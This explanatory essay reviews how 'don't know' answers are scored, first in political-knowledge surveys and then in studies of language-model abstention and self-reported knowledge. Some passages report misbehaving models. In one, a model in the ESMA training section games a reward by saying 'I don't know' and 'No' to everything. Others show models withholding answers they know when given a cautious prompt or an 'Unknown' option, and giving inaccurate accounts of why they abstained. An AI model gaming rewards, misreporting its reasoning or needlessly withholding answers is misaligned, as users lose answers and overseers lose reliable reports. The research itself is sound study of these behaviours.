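Political scientists have argued about how to score "don't know" replies. Surveys of political knowledge usually count correct answers, so a wrong answer and a "don't know" both score zero. Jeffery Mondak objected to this in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2000). Suppose two people each know the answers to four out of ten four-option questions. One guesses on the remaining six and gets 1.5 of them right on average, for a score of 5.5. The other says "don't know" to all six and scores 4, although both know the same amount.

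Mondak and colleagues argued that personality affects how readily people guess, so surveys that offer "don't know" understate what the public knows and distort comparisons between groups. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions that don't explicitly offer "don't know", as is common in educational testing. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, a study of adolescents, examines whether such surveys measure one latent construct or two, knowledge and the propensity to respond.

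If people who say "don't know" have knowledge their reply doesn't show, they should do better than chance when an interviewer presses them for an answer.

### A correction for guessing

Suppose 200 people say "don't know" to a four-option question, and each then gives a best guess. Eighty of them, or 40%, are right. Some of the 80 knew the answer and some were lucky. If k is the share who knew, and everyone else guessed at random, then

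0.40 = k + (1 − k) / 4

which gives k = 0.20. So 40 people knew the answer, and of the 160 who guessed, a quarter (another 40) happened to be right. With m options and a success rate of p, the general formula is

k = (mp − 1) / (m − 1)

The same success rate implies very different amounts of hidden knowledge depending on the number of options.

| Correct when made to answer | Two options | Three options | Four options |
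| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |

A success rate at chance doesn't prove that nobody knew. If exactly 50 of the 200 people were right, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The true success rate could be 31%, which would mean that 8% knew the answer.

The formula also assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea. If all 200 people could rule out two of the four options and guessed between the other two, about half would be right and the formula would give k = 33%, even though none of them knew the answer. A tempting wrong option can lower k instead, and makes it negative if the success rate falls below 25%.

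### What happened when surveys discouraged "don't know"

Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested the claim in 2011 with two national survey experiments. They randomised how the survey treated "don't know" and compared a version that discouraged the reply with one that did not. Random assignment should make the groups about equally knowledgeable, so a difference in correct answers should come from how the survey treated the reply.

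A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people know more. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people say "don't know" to a four-option question when the survey encourages it, and only 100 of another 1,000 do so when the survey discourages it. Even if the 200 extra answers are all blind guesses, about 50 will be correct, which raises the public's score by five percentage points.

Luskin and Bullock found that discouraging "don't know" answers made the public look better informed. They concluded, in a passage quoted by the blog What People Know in *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), that the improvement was spurious for closed questions and real but slight for open ones, where a blind guess is rarely right. They advised against discouraging "don't know" and thought the only remaining issue was whether to encourage it.

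Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith had already tested the prediction more directly in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2008). They asked people who had chosen "don't know" for a best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance. Miller and Orr favoured removing the option altogether in *Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation*, and their web survey produced higher estimates of knowledge without it. But guessing alone would also raise the estimates, so this result is only weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

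Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model instead of pressing people to answer. The model treats correct, incorrect and "don't know" as three separate outcomes and estimates how each relates to a person's knowledge. "Don't know" indicated less knowledge than either a correct or an incorrect answer. This held for people who scored high and low on each of five standard personality traits. Mondak therefore seems to have been right that surveys lose information by scoring both incorrect and "don't know" answers as zero, but wrong about what "don't know" indicates.

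### Where some knowledge stays hidden

One of the two researchers who ran the 2011 experiments later wrote, in a reader comment on the magazine The Argument, that women's "don't know" replies in their data concealed some knowledge, while men's concealed none. In both groups, the reply usually reflected real ignorance. A survey that counts only correct answers would therefore slightly understate women's knowledge relative to men's, which is a failure of invariance between groups even though the average effect is small.

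Brown and Pope (2021) found a larger exception, reported in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*. They replicated Luskin and Bullock's result on two online platforms, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys. But on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, respondents did answer "don't know" to questions they knew something about. Brown and Pope attribute this to the workers' regular experience of attention checks and other quality controls, which condition them to avoid errors. This explanation is plausible, though the workers could differ from other respondents in other ways too. If it is right, "don't know" on the same kind of question can mean "I have no idea" from one group and "I'm not sure enough to risk an answer" from another.

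Too little time or effort can lower a score, as can reluctance to guess. In *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them*, Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia ran experiments within a representative survey of more than 1,200 Americans. They paid some participants for correct answers and gave others more time, which raised the number of correct answers by 11–24%. A typical survey can therefore miss answers that people could give with more effort or time, even if their "don't know" replies are sincere when given.

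When more people say "don't know" to a question, those who do answer it also tend to be less confident. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The share of "don't know" replies to a question explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered it, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.7 in size. This compares questions, so it doesn't show that a person who often says "don't know" is less confident in general.

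### Applying the methods to language models

A tester can use most of these designs on language models with little change. They can ask the same question in different formats, count "don't know" separately from wrong answers, and require an answer after each "don't know" to see whether those answers are correct more often than by chance.

Sample size is harder to match with language models. Goecke and colleagues had 300 separate people for their factor models, but a set of about 300 language models would include many that are closely related to each other.

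People normally answer an item only once, because they would remember it the second time, so Goecke and colleagues had to spread the formats across groups in one study and use different questions for each format in the other. But a language model without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh, so a tester can put every question to every model in every format and compare the replies item by item.

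Asking one model the same question 200 times differs from asking 200 people, because a model that leans towards one wrong option may choose it nearly every time. The correction for guessing will then give a negative figure for that question. A model that habitually picks the first option when unsure will look knowledgeable whenever the right answer comes first. The tester therefore needs many questions, with the options in random order, for the formula to give a sensible average.

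The human results may not apply to language models. Most people's "don't know" replies proved sincere, but the Mechanical Turk result suggests that this depends on what respondents have learned about the consequences of errors. Developers can penalise wrong answers heavily in training, which might teach a model to withhold answers it could have given. The perfect correlation between formats may not hold for models either, since Calderon and colleagues found that strong models fail to recall many facts they have stored, and the gap between what is stored and what is recalled could differ between models.

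## "Do you know the answer?" compared with asking the question

If a tester asks a model "Do you know which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?", the model might say "yes" because it has checked whether it can produce the answer, or because the question looks like the kind most models get right. Either habit would produce plausible averages, so the tester has to compare the yes/no reports with the answers question by question.

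### P(IK) and P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later studies build on. P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it proposes any answer, of the chance that it will answer a question correctly. P(True) is its estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks, so did listing several of the model's other attempts. With these additions, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, so a developer could use P(True) as an external cutoff.

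To produce P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in the large trivia dataset TriviaQA and trained an extra numerical output to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was higher for a question the model could answer than for one it couldn't about 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a word-prediction task it had not been trained on, the figure was 61%. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

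Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measured only how hard a question is for any model. They took two models of the same size, trained on different data, and selected the trivia questions that only one of them got right.

| | 650 questions only model A got right | 826 questions only model B got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

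Each model gave higher estimates to the questions it could answer itself. A single scale of difficulty shared by both models can't produce this pattern, so P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, but the gaps were only about six percentage points. In another test, a predictor of A's correct answers worked equally well whether the researchers built it from A or from B, which suggests that most of what P(IK) captured was common to both.

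Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied models without the further training that turns them into assistants, and warned that such training would harm calibration. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) qualifies their results, citing more recent studies in which the reliability of stated confidence depended strongly on the prompt and on how researchers extracted the number. It also sets P(True) the harder test of improving on the probability the model originally gave its answer.

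### Three prompts for the same question

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts on the same trivia questions. Each prompt started a fresh conversation, so the model never saw its other replies.

| Prompt | Instruction | What counts as a report of ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Answer the question with keywords | Nothing; the researchers score the answer as right or wrong |
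| Meta | "Do you know the answer to the following question?" | "No" |
| Permission | The direct prompt, with leave to reply "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The meta prompt tells the model to reply "Yes" only if it knows the answer and is sure of it. The permission prompt doesn't mention being sure. A model that follows both instructions closely should therefore report ignorance more often under the meta prompt, even if it uses the same knowledge for both.

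The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the model says "Yes" and answers correctly or says "No" and answers wrongly. It can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had a raw agreement of 90.7%, the highest of three commercial models, but it would have scored 92.7% by always saying "Yes", because it answered that share of the questions correctly. Its published rates imply that it said "Yes" to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

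Park and colleagues therefore rely on a measure called d′ (d-prime), which compares those two percentages:

d′ = z(share of "Yes" when the answer is right) − z(share of "Yes" when the answer is wrong)

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the report carries no information about the answer, and the paper treats 1 as moderate. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, while GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.95.

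This separates the two kinds of change that matter for measurement invariance. d′ is like a loading, since it reflects how strongly the report depends on whether the model can answer. A general reluctance to say "Yes" is like a threshold and does not change d′. The analogy is loose because d′ describes one model across many questions, while the factor models described earlier compare many models.

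ESMA, the paper's training method, makes 32 slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and moves the model towards the better copies. It repeats this 750 times. A copy earns one point for a correct direct answer and another if its reply to the meta question, "Do you know the answer?", matches whether that answer was correct. When training rewarded only the match, a model learned to reach perfect but useless agreement by answering "I don't know" to every direct question and "No" to every meta question.

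In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 with training, while accuracy barely changed. The published rates imply that, both before and after training, the model answered "Yes" for 58% of the questions it got right. For questions it got wrong, the rate fell from 50% to 23%. The improvement therefore came from fewer false claims to know, with no general shift towards "No".

### Whether the gain carries over to another prompt

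ESMA's training did not include the permission prompt, so that prompt tests whether the gain depends on the format. In the table below, the second-to-last row compares its "I don't know" replies with correctness, and the last row counts the questions on which all three prompts are consistent.

| Measure, before → after training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
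| d′, direct and meta prompts | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Raw agreement, direct and meta prompts | 53% → 69% | 63% → 70% | 62% → 70% | 57% → 78% |
| Agreement under the permission prompt | 52% → 65% | 60% → 78% | 60% → 67% | 85% → 83% |
| All three prompts consistent | 31% → 46% | 29% → 60% | 35% → 55% | 47% → 72% |

The gain carried over in most cases. Before training, the three smaller models were consistent on about a third of the questions, compared with the quarter expected from three coin flips. After training, they were consistent on 46% to 60%, so they still gave conflicting evidence on many questions. Unlike d′, neither permission-prompt score corrects for a general tendency to abstain, so part of the gain could be a change in the threshold for abstaining.

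A better score on the meta prompt doesn't guarantee better reports elsewhere. Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.70, but consistency across the three prompts rose only from 31% to 34%. R-Tuning, a method that teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, did very well on its own measure of abstention but lowered d′ on the meta prompt from 0.44 to −0.24. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that training a model to abstain can fail to improve its yes/no reports or even make them worse.

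The researchers then gave translated questions to models that ESMA had trained only in English. The results for the 1.5B model are below, with the shares of "Yes" answers inferred from the published scores.

| Before → after training | Chinese | Korean | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct direct answers | 7% → 6% | 3% → 2% | 10% → 8% |
| "Yes" to the meta prompt | 93% → 97% | 26% → 36% | 85% → 67% |
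| Raw agreement | 13% → 8% | 73% → 64% | 24% → 39% |
| d′ | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.63 |

The model's d′ rose in all three languages but stayed low in Chinese and Korean. Raw agreement fell in those two because the model claimed to know more answers than before and got nearly all of them wrong. The untrained model could answer very few questions in either language, yet it claimed to know 93% in Chinese and 26% in Korean. Most of that difference must come from its threshold for saying "Yes". A tester comparing the raw rates would conclude that the model was far more aware of its ignorance in Korean, although d′ was low in both languages.

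### Equal rates on different questions

A tester might know only how often a model replies "don't know" under the meta and permission prompts. Suppose the model does so for 40 of 100 questions under each prompt.

| | Permission prompt: "I don't know" | Permission prompt: gives an answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Meta prompt: "No"** | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| **Meta prompt: "Yes"** | 22 | 38 | 60 |
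| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two formats have identical rates of reported ignorance, and a paired test would find no difference between them because the 44 disagreements split evenly. But the model reported ignorance under both prompts on only 18 of the 62 questions where it did so at least once. Its replies match on 56 of the 100 questions, and unrelated replies with the same rates would match on about 52 (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52). A "No" to the meta prompt would therefore help little in predicting whether the model will answer that question when allowed to abstain.

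A low overlap has at least two possible explanations. The reports might depend on different things, or both might depend weakly on the same knowledge, with chance deciding most of the replies. Repeating each prompt several times would help to distinguish these explanations. If the meta prompt produces "No" for the same questions every time, and the permission prompt produces "I don't know" for a different set just as consistently, the reports depend on different things.

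### Knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A high d′ doesn't show that a model's reports reflect its own knowledge. Suppose a model gets 70% of 50 easy questions right and 30% of 50 hard ones, and says "Yes" to every easy question and "No" to every hard one. It then says "Yes" to 35 of the 50 questions it gets right (70%) and 15 of the 50 it gets wrong (30%), for a d′ of 1.05. That is slightly above the 1.02 that Qwen2.5 3B scored on TriviaQA after training, even though the hypothetical model's reports don't distinguish the easy questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

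Park and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts in two ways. First, they tested the trained models on three other sets of factual questions, where habits specific to TriviaQA should be less useful. At all three model sizes they tested there, d′ rose on every set, for example from 0.19 to 0.79 on one set for the 1.5B model. This makes it unlikely that the models had only learned which TriviaQA topics they were good at. They could still have learned to judge how difficult trivia questions are in general.

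For the second test, they taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events until it could answer about half of the questions. ESMA training on ordinary trivia then raised d′ on the invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never seen a meta prompt about them. General knowledge of what is famous or obscure can't explain this gain, but familiarity might, because the model learned the facts from question-and-answer pairs and could have been recognising questions it had already seen.

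Neither test compares models on the same questions the way Kadavath and colleagues did. A tester could run ESMA on two models with different knowledge and check whether each says "Yes" more often to the questions only it can answer. The study shows that yes/no reports can become much more informative about correctness, but without that comparison it doesn't show how much of the information is specific to the model.

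Consistency alone is even weaker evidence. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trained models by rewarding consistency across eight judgements of whether they could do a task. The models improved on a separate test of recognising unanswerable questions, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task, so a model that wrongly called a task feasible all eight times would receive the full reward.

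### Whether confidence causes abstention

Multiple-choice questions offer a different way to compare knowledge with reports of ignorance, because researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the options. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether that confidence determines when a model abstains. They converted 1,000 hard factual questions to a four-option format and ran the experiment in four phases.

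In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option, adjusted so that confidence matched accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked for a verbal rating, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip. A ten-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was around 77%. On a standardised scale, the effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of question difficulty. Confidence was also a strong predictor in Gemma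 3 27B, but difficulty still had a significant effect of its own.

The difficulty score was the share of 20 attempts, with the options shuffled, on which GPT-4o chose the right answer. Under the sampling rules that Cheng and colleagues and others use, this score roughly measures whether GPT-4o knows the answer. So GPT-4o's abstentions tracked its confidence on one attempt much more closely than how reliably it could answer correctly. This counts against the idea that the model abstains on questions that are hard in general, but it also makes abstention an indirect guide to knowledge. Even confidence explained less than half of the variation in abstention.

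The results are harder to interpret because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some choices of the fifth option may therefore have meant "none of these is right" rather than ignorance. Kadavath and colleagues had found that replacing an option with "none of the above" harmed accuracy and calibration.

The causal evidence comes from the third phase, which used Gemma 3 27B because the researchers needed access to its internal activations. They averaged the activations separately over 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it was not, and used the difference between the averages as a "confidence direction". They then added or subtracted this direction while the model answered 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards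 high confidence, and about 28% with no push.

A swing of almost 60 points shows that something along this direction affects abstention, but it is less clear that this is purely confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction may include a tendency to pick the fifth option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability of abstaining, and Gemma always chose the most probable option, so the measure is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The swing in abstention is therefore stronger evidence than the 67% figure.

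In the fourth phase, the prompt gave a cutoff between 0% and 100% and instructed the model to abstain if its confidence was lower. The model abstained more often at higher cutoffs, but its first-phase confidence still affected abstention about as much as the cutoff did. In factor-model terms, the instruction moved the threshold, while the replies still depended on the same underlying quantity.

The models applied the cutoff differently, however. One point of confidence offset 1.80 points of cutoff in GPT-4o, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. GPT-4o was also very cautious. At 80% confidence it should have answered under any cutoff below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a cutoff of about 46%. The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cutoff reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used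 one that made Gemma abstain every time at a cutoff of 100%. A tester who gave both models the original prompt could have mistaken Gemma's response to the wording for a lack of awareness.

The verbal ratings correlated with the probability-based confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models the researchers analysed, each measure predicted abstention after they had controlled for the other, even though the verbal rating was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures can therefore disagree on many questions, and abstention seems to depend partly on both.

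### What a numeric rating measures

Asking for a rating may also change the state being measured. Martorell and Bianchi examined this in *Don't Ask* (2026), using ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. These are temporary states, so the study doesn't test reports of knowledge or self-descriptions of character, but the same problem could affect any numeric self-report.

The researchers recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After every turn, they asked the model to rate one of its states from 0 to 9, then left the question and reply out of the rest of the conversation. They also trained probes to estimate each state from the model's internal activations, and took probe readings before and after the question.

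The question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary message. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply moved them by the same amount, so the shift wasn't specific to questions about feelings. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards. The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so some of the increase may be the probe picking up the number the model is about to give.

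Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the ratings depend on this internal information. However, they are not very specific. The rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only nine of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give eight on average. A comparison with shuffled probes found only a weak preference for the right probe. This resembles a failure of configural invariance, in which an item meant to measure one latent variable also depends on others.

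Asking "Do you know the answer?" shouldn't erase a fact stored in a model's parameters, but the model's estimate of its own knowledge may be less stable. Park and colleagues give an example in which an untrained model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal when asked directly, but said it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. Using a fresh conversation for each prompt keeps one reply from influencing the next, but it can't remove the effect of the wording within a prompt.

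## Adding "Unknown" to the answer options

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested how adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers affects models' responses to questions that have a definite answer. They gave three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 500 questions from each of six sets, once with the usual options and once with "Unknown" added.

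Two of the sets, FLD and FOLIO, contain logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis is true or false. The other four sets contain multiple-choice questions with four options. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Question set | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
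| FLD (artificial logic problems, true/false) | 72.3% | 43.4% | 50.1% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by people, true/false) | 86.4% | 75.5% | 19.0% |
| LogiQA (civil-service reasoning questions, four options) | 64.6% | 62.5% | 5.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects, four options) | 85.1% | 84.8% | 1.9% |
| MedQA (medical licensing questions, four options) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 1.4% |
| ARC (school science questions, four options) | 97.0% | 96.9% | 0.5% |

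On the logic problems, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Ling and colleagues call the effect "abstention inflation". They argue that adding an option can be enough to trigger it, and that the models can often answer the questions they decline. There is strong evidence that the new prompt changes the models' behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the models knew the answers.

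### The label and the instruction

The effect hardly depends on what the third option is called. Relabelling the options A (true), B (false) and C (unknown) changed abstention by 1.7 points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even replacing it with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed abstention by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

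However, the new prompt changed the question as well as the answer options. The original FLD prompt asked whether the hypothesis was true or false, while the new one asked whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". The researchers kept this wording in the relabelling and random-word tests, so a model given the options "True", "False" and "Cerulean" could infer that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". To isolate the effect of the extra option, a tester would have to add "Cerulean" while still asking only whether the hypothesis is true or false.

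The instruction in the four-option prompts stayed the same when "Unknown" was added, which may explain part of the contrast between the two kinds of question. The two kinds also differ in content and in the number of options. LogiQA questions involve reasoning and are hard for these models, yet the models rarely chose "Unknown" on them, so reasoning and difficulty don't seem to be enough to produce the large effect.

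Models can also abstain often on four-option questions. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on more than half of their factual questions when the prompt urged caution. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% in the same phase, so the effect of such a prompt can vary greatly between models.

### "Unknown" as a claim about the question

In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the facts given don't settle the matter. Suppose the facts are that every band that played at the Boardwalk came from Manchester, and that Oasis came from Manchester. The hypothesis is that Oasis played at the Boardwalk. A model that knows Oasis did play there should still answer "Unknown", because the hypothesis doesn't follow from the two facts. This answer is a claim about the problem, so it isn't a report of the model's own ignorance.

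FLD and FOLIO include problems of this kind, for which "Unknown" is the correct answer. The models chose it for 85.1% of them, but also wrongly chose it for 34.5% of the problems with a definite answer. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4, so the models distinguish the two kinds fairly well.

This meaning of "Unknown" also makes the models' explanations less puzzling. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult and they gave up, or because the information was insufficient. For 94.6–100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and question set, the models answered that the information was insufficient. The researchers interpret this as the models denying an ability they have. But a model that has just called a hypothesis undetermined would contradict itself by saying that it gave up. Its explanation is wrong, since the facts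 do determine the answer, but it could be repeating its earlier mistake.

One published example looks like such a mistake. GPT-5.4-nano had to link five facts to prove that "Kendra is presidential". With "Unknown" available, it stopped after writing that one of the necessary steps was not directly stated. Without that option, it found the whole chain. A prompt that allows only "true" or "false" implies that there is an answer, which may lead the model to search for longer.

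### How many answers the models knew

The researchers then made the models choose "true" or "false" for the problems on which they had abstained. The models got 66.1% right. After the correction for chance, this implies that they could have answered about 32% of these problems without guessing. The estimate ranges from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and question set.

Even 32% may be too high, because the rerun continued the same conversation, with an instruction to pay more attention and a hint that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". A correct answer shows that the model can solve the problem with a hint and a second try, but not that it had the solution when it chose "Unknown".

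The published averages allow a rough estimate, without the hint, of how many of the abstained problems the models knew. Adding "Unknown" reduced correct answers by 19.8 points and produced 34.5 points of abstentions. If no answers switched between true and false, the models had got 19.8 / 34.5 = 57% of the abstained problems right before "Unknown" was added, which implies that they knew only about 15% of them and guessed the rest. When they did answer with "Unknown" available, they were right about 91% of the time. The abstentions were therefore concentrated on problems where the models did little better than chance, as one would want.

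Both estimates also assume that guesses are right half the time. A model that answers "false" whenever it can't find a proof will get every false hypothesis right without working out the answer. The full sets are evenly split between true and false, but the problems on which the model abstained may not be. If two thirds of them were false, answering "false" to all of them would score 67%.

The same calculation suggests more hidden knowledge on the factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues used. GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions, while it abstained on 56.6%. Assuming again that it didn't switch between answers, it had originally answered about 60% of the abstained questions correctly. Correcting for guessing among four options suggests that it knew about 46% of them. These estimates are approximate because GPT-4o's original choice remained its top choice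 among the four answers on only 82% of the questions. Still, a prompt that urges caution can apparently lead a model to withhold many answers it knows.

### Reasoning traces and layers

Ling and colleagues argue that the correct answer is present inside the model until its later layers override it. They first looked for it in the models' written reasoning, using a separate classifier to judge whether each text supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The classifier did not find the correct answer in 34.4% of the texts written without "Unknown" as an option and 37.0% of those written with it, a much smaller change than the fall in accuracy. But on problems where the models abstained, it found the correct answer in 40.6% of the texts and the opposite answer in 37.4%. The researchers acknowledge that this split is indistinguishable from chance.

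Their case study shows how easy it is to read too much into such texts. The facts of one FOLIO problem imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone, so the hypothesis that Jack is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote only that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone, and abstained. The researchers count this reasoning as matching the correct answer, "false". But the model had shown only that the hypothesis needn't be true, which doesn't establish that it is false.

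The evidence about layers comes from Olmo-3-7B, an open model. At each of its 33 layers, the researchers estimated how strongly the model favoured "unknown" over the two definite answers. Adding the option raised this preference mainly in the last eight layers. But the method didn't test whether the middle layers contained the correct answer, and a word should become more likely once the prompt lists it as a permitted answer.

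The comparison between versions of Olmo is more informative. On a logarithmic scale, the average rise over those last layers was 13.9 in the version trained on example replies to instructions, 4.7 in the untuned base model, and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model with reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning also increased both abstention and accuracy in the two smallest of four Gemma models, but it barely changed abstention in the two largest.

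Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof, though it could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps. It was fairly stable: for about two thirds of the problems, the models abstained on all three further attempts. The position of "Unknown" and the randomness of the model's output affected abstention much less than whether the option was included.

The results therefore support the narrower claim that offering "undetermined" as an answer makes these models misjudge many logic problems they could otherwise solve. The effect may differ in size in public versions of the commercial models, because the study used versions hosted by a partner company, and the researchers warn that these performed very differently. The two prompts also set different tasks, since only the three-option prompt requires the model to judge whether the facts settle the matter. A change in abstention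 between the prompts therefore does not cleanly test whether a single tendency to admit ignorance holds across formats.

### When different reasons to abstain share an option

An abstention option can also mean that none of the listed answers is right. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from mathematics questions and let models abstain. On questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run, Gemini 3.0 Flash abstained 67.5% of the time when told to abstain if uncertain, and 90.9% when told to abstain if no option was valid. The two instructions aren't interchangeable, because a model that can solve a question has no reason to be uncertain when the correct option is missing.

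The option's label can also affect how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in difficult clinical cases with one of three abstention options. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in over 50% of cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. Ling and colleagues may have found no such difference between labels because their instruction had already defined the third option. When Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", 17 models on average chose "I don't know" only 5–9% of the time and a wrong answer 52–71% of the time, depending on the question set.

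Adding an option can also affect measures of uncertainty. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that adding an abstention option generally increased models' measured uncertainty on medical questions more than removing essential information did. Their measure counts how many options must be kept to include the correct one 90% of the time, so part of the increase may come simply from having one more option to count.

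### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

A question is unanswerable if nobody could give a definite answer to it as worded. An answer is unknown to a model if the question has one but the model can't give it. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared questions a model answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly, and questions with no definite answer. The study used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

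Wagner trained one classifier on the probabilities the model assigned to its output and another on the model's internal activations. The figures below are the share of pairs each classifier ranked correctly, where chance is 50%.

| Comparison | Output probabilities | Internal activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and wrong answers | 64–84% | 59–88% |
| Answerable and unanswerable questions | 54–67% | 97–99% |

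The models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones they got wrong, so a confidence cutoff can't tell the two apart. A classifier using the models' activations seemed to separate them almost perfectly, but one that saw only the words of the questions reached 87%, because the unanswerable ones used different vocabulary. On real questions from Reddit, some with a false premise, the words-only classifier fell to 59% and the activation classifier to 69–73%, while output probabilities were at or near chance.

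Without an instruction to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B objected to none of the questions with a false premise. With the instruction, it objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of the sound questions. The instruction made the model object much more readily, but the model distinguished poorly between the two kinds of question (d′ was only about 0.5).

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models either answer each question, label it as faulty, or say that it exceeded their own limits. It scored each kind of abstention from 0 to 100, based on how many of the relevant cases the model caught and how often its label was right. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising faulty questions but 29.0 for recognising its own limits. On reasoning questions, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length scored zero for recognising its limits,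 compared with 84.8 for the standard version. GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 on the same measure, so extended reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Because the models had a separate label for their own limits, these results are better evidence that models wrongly blame the question than the explanations that Ling and colleagues collected.

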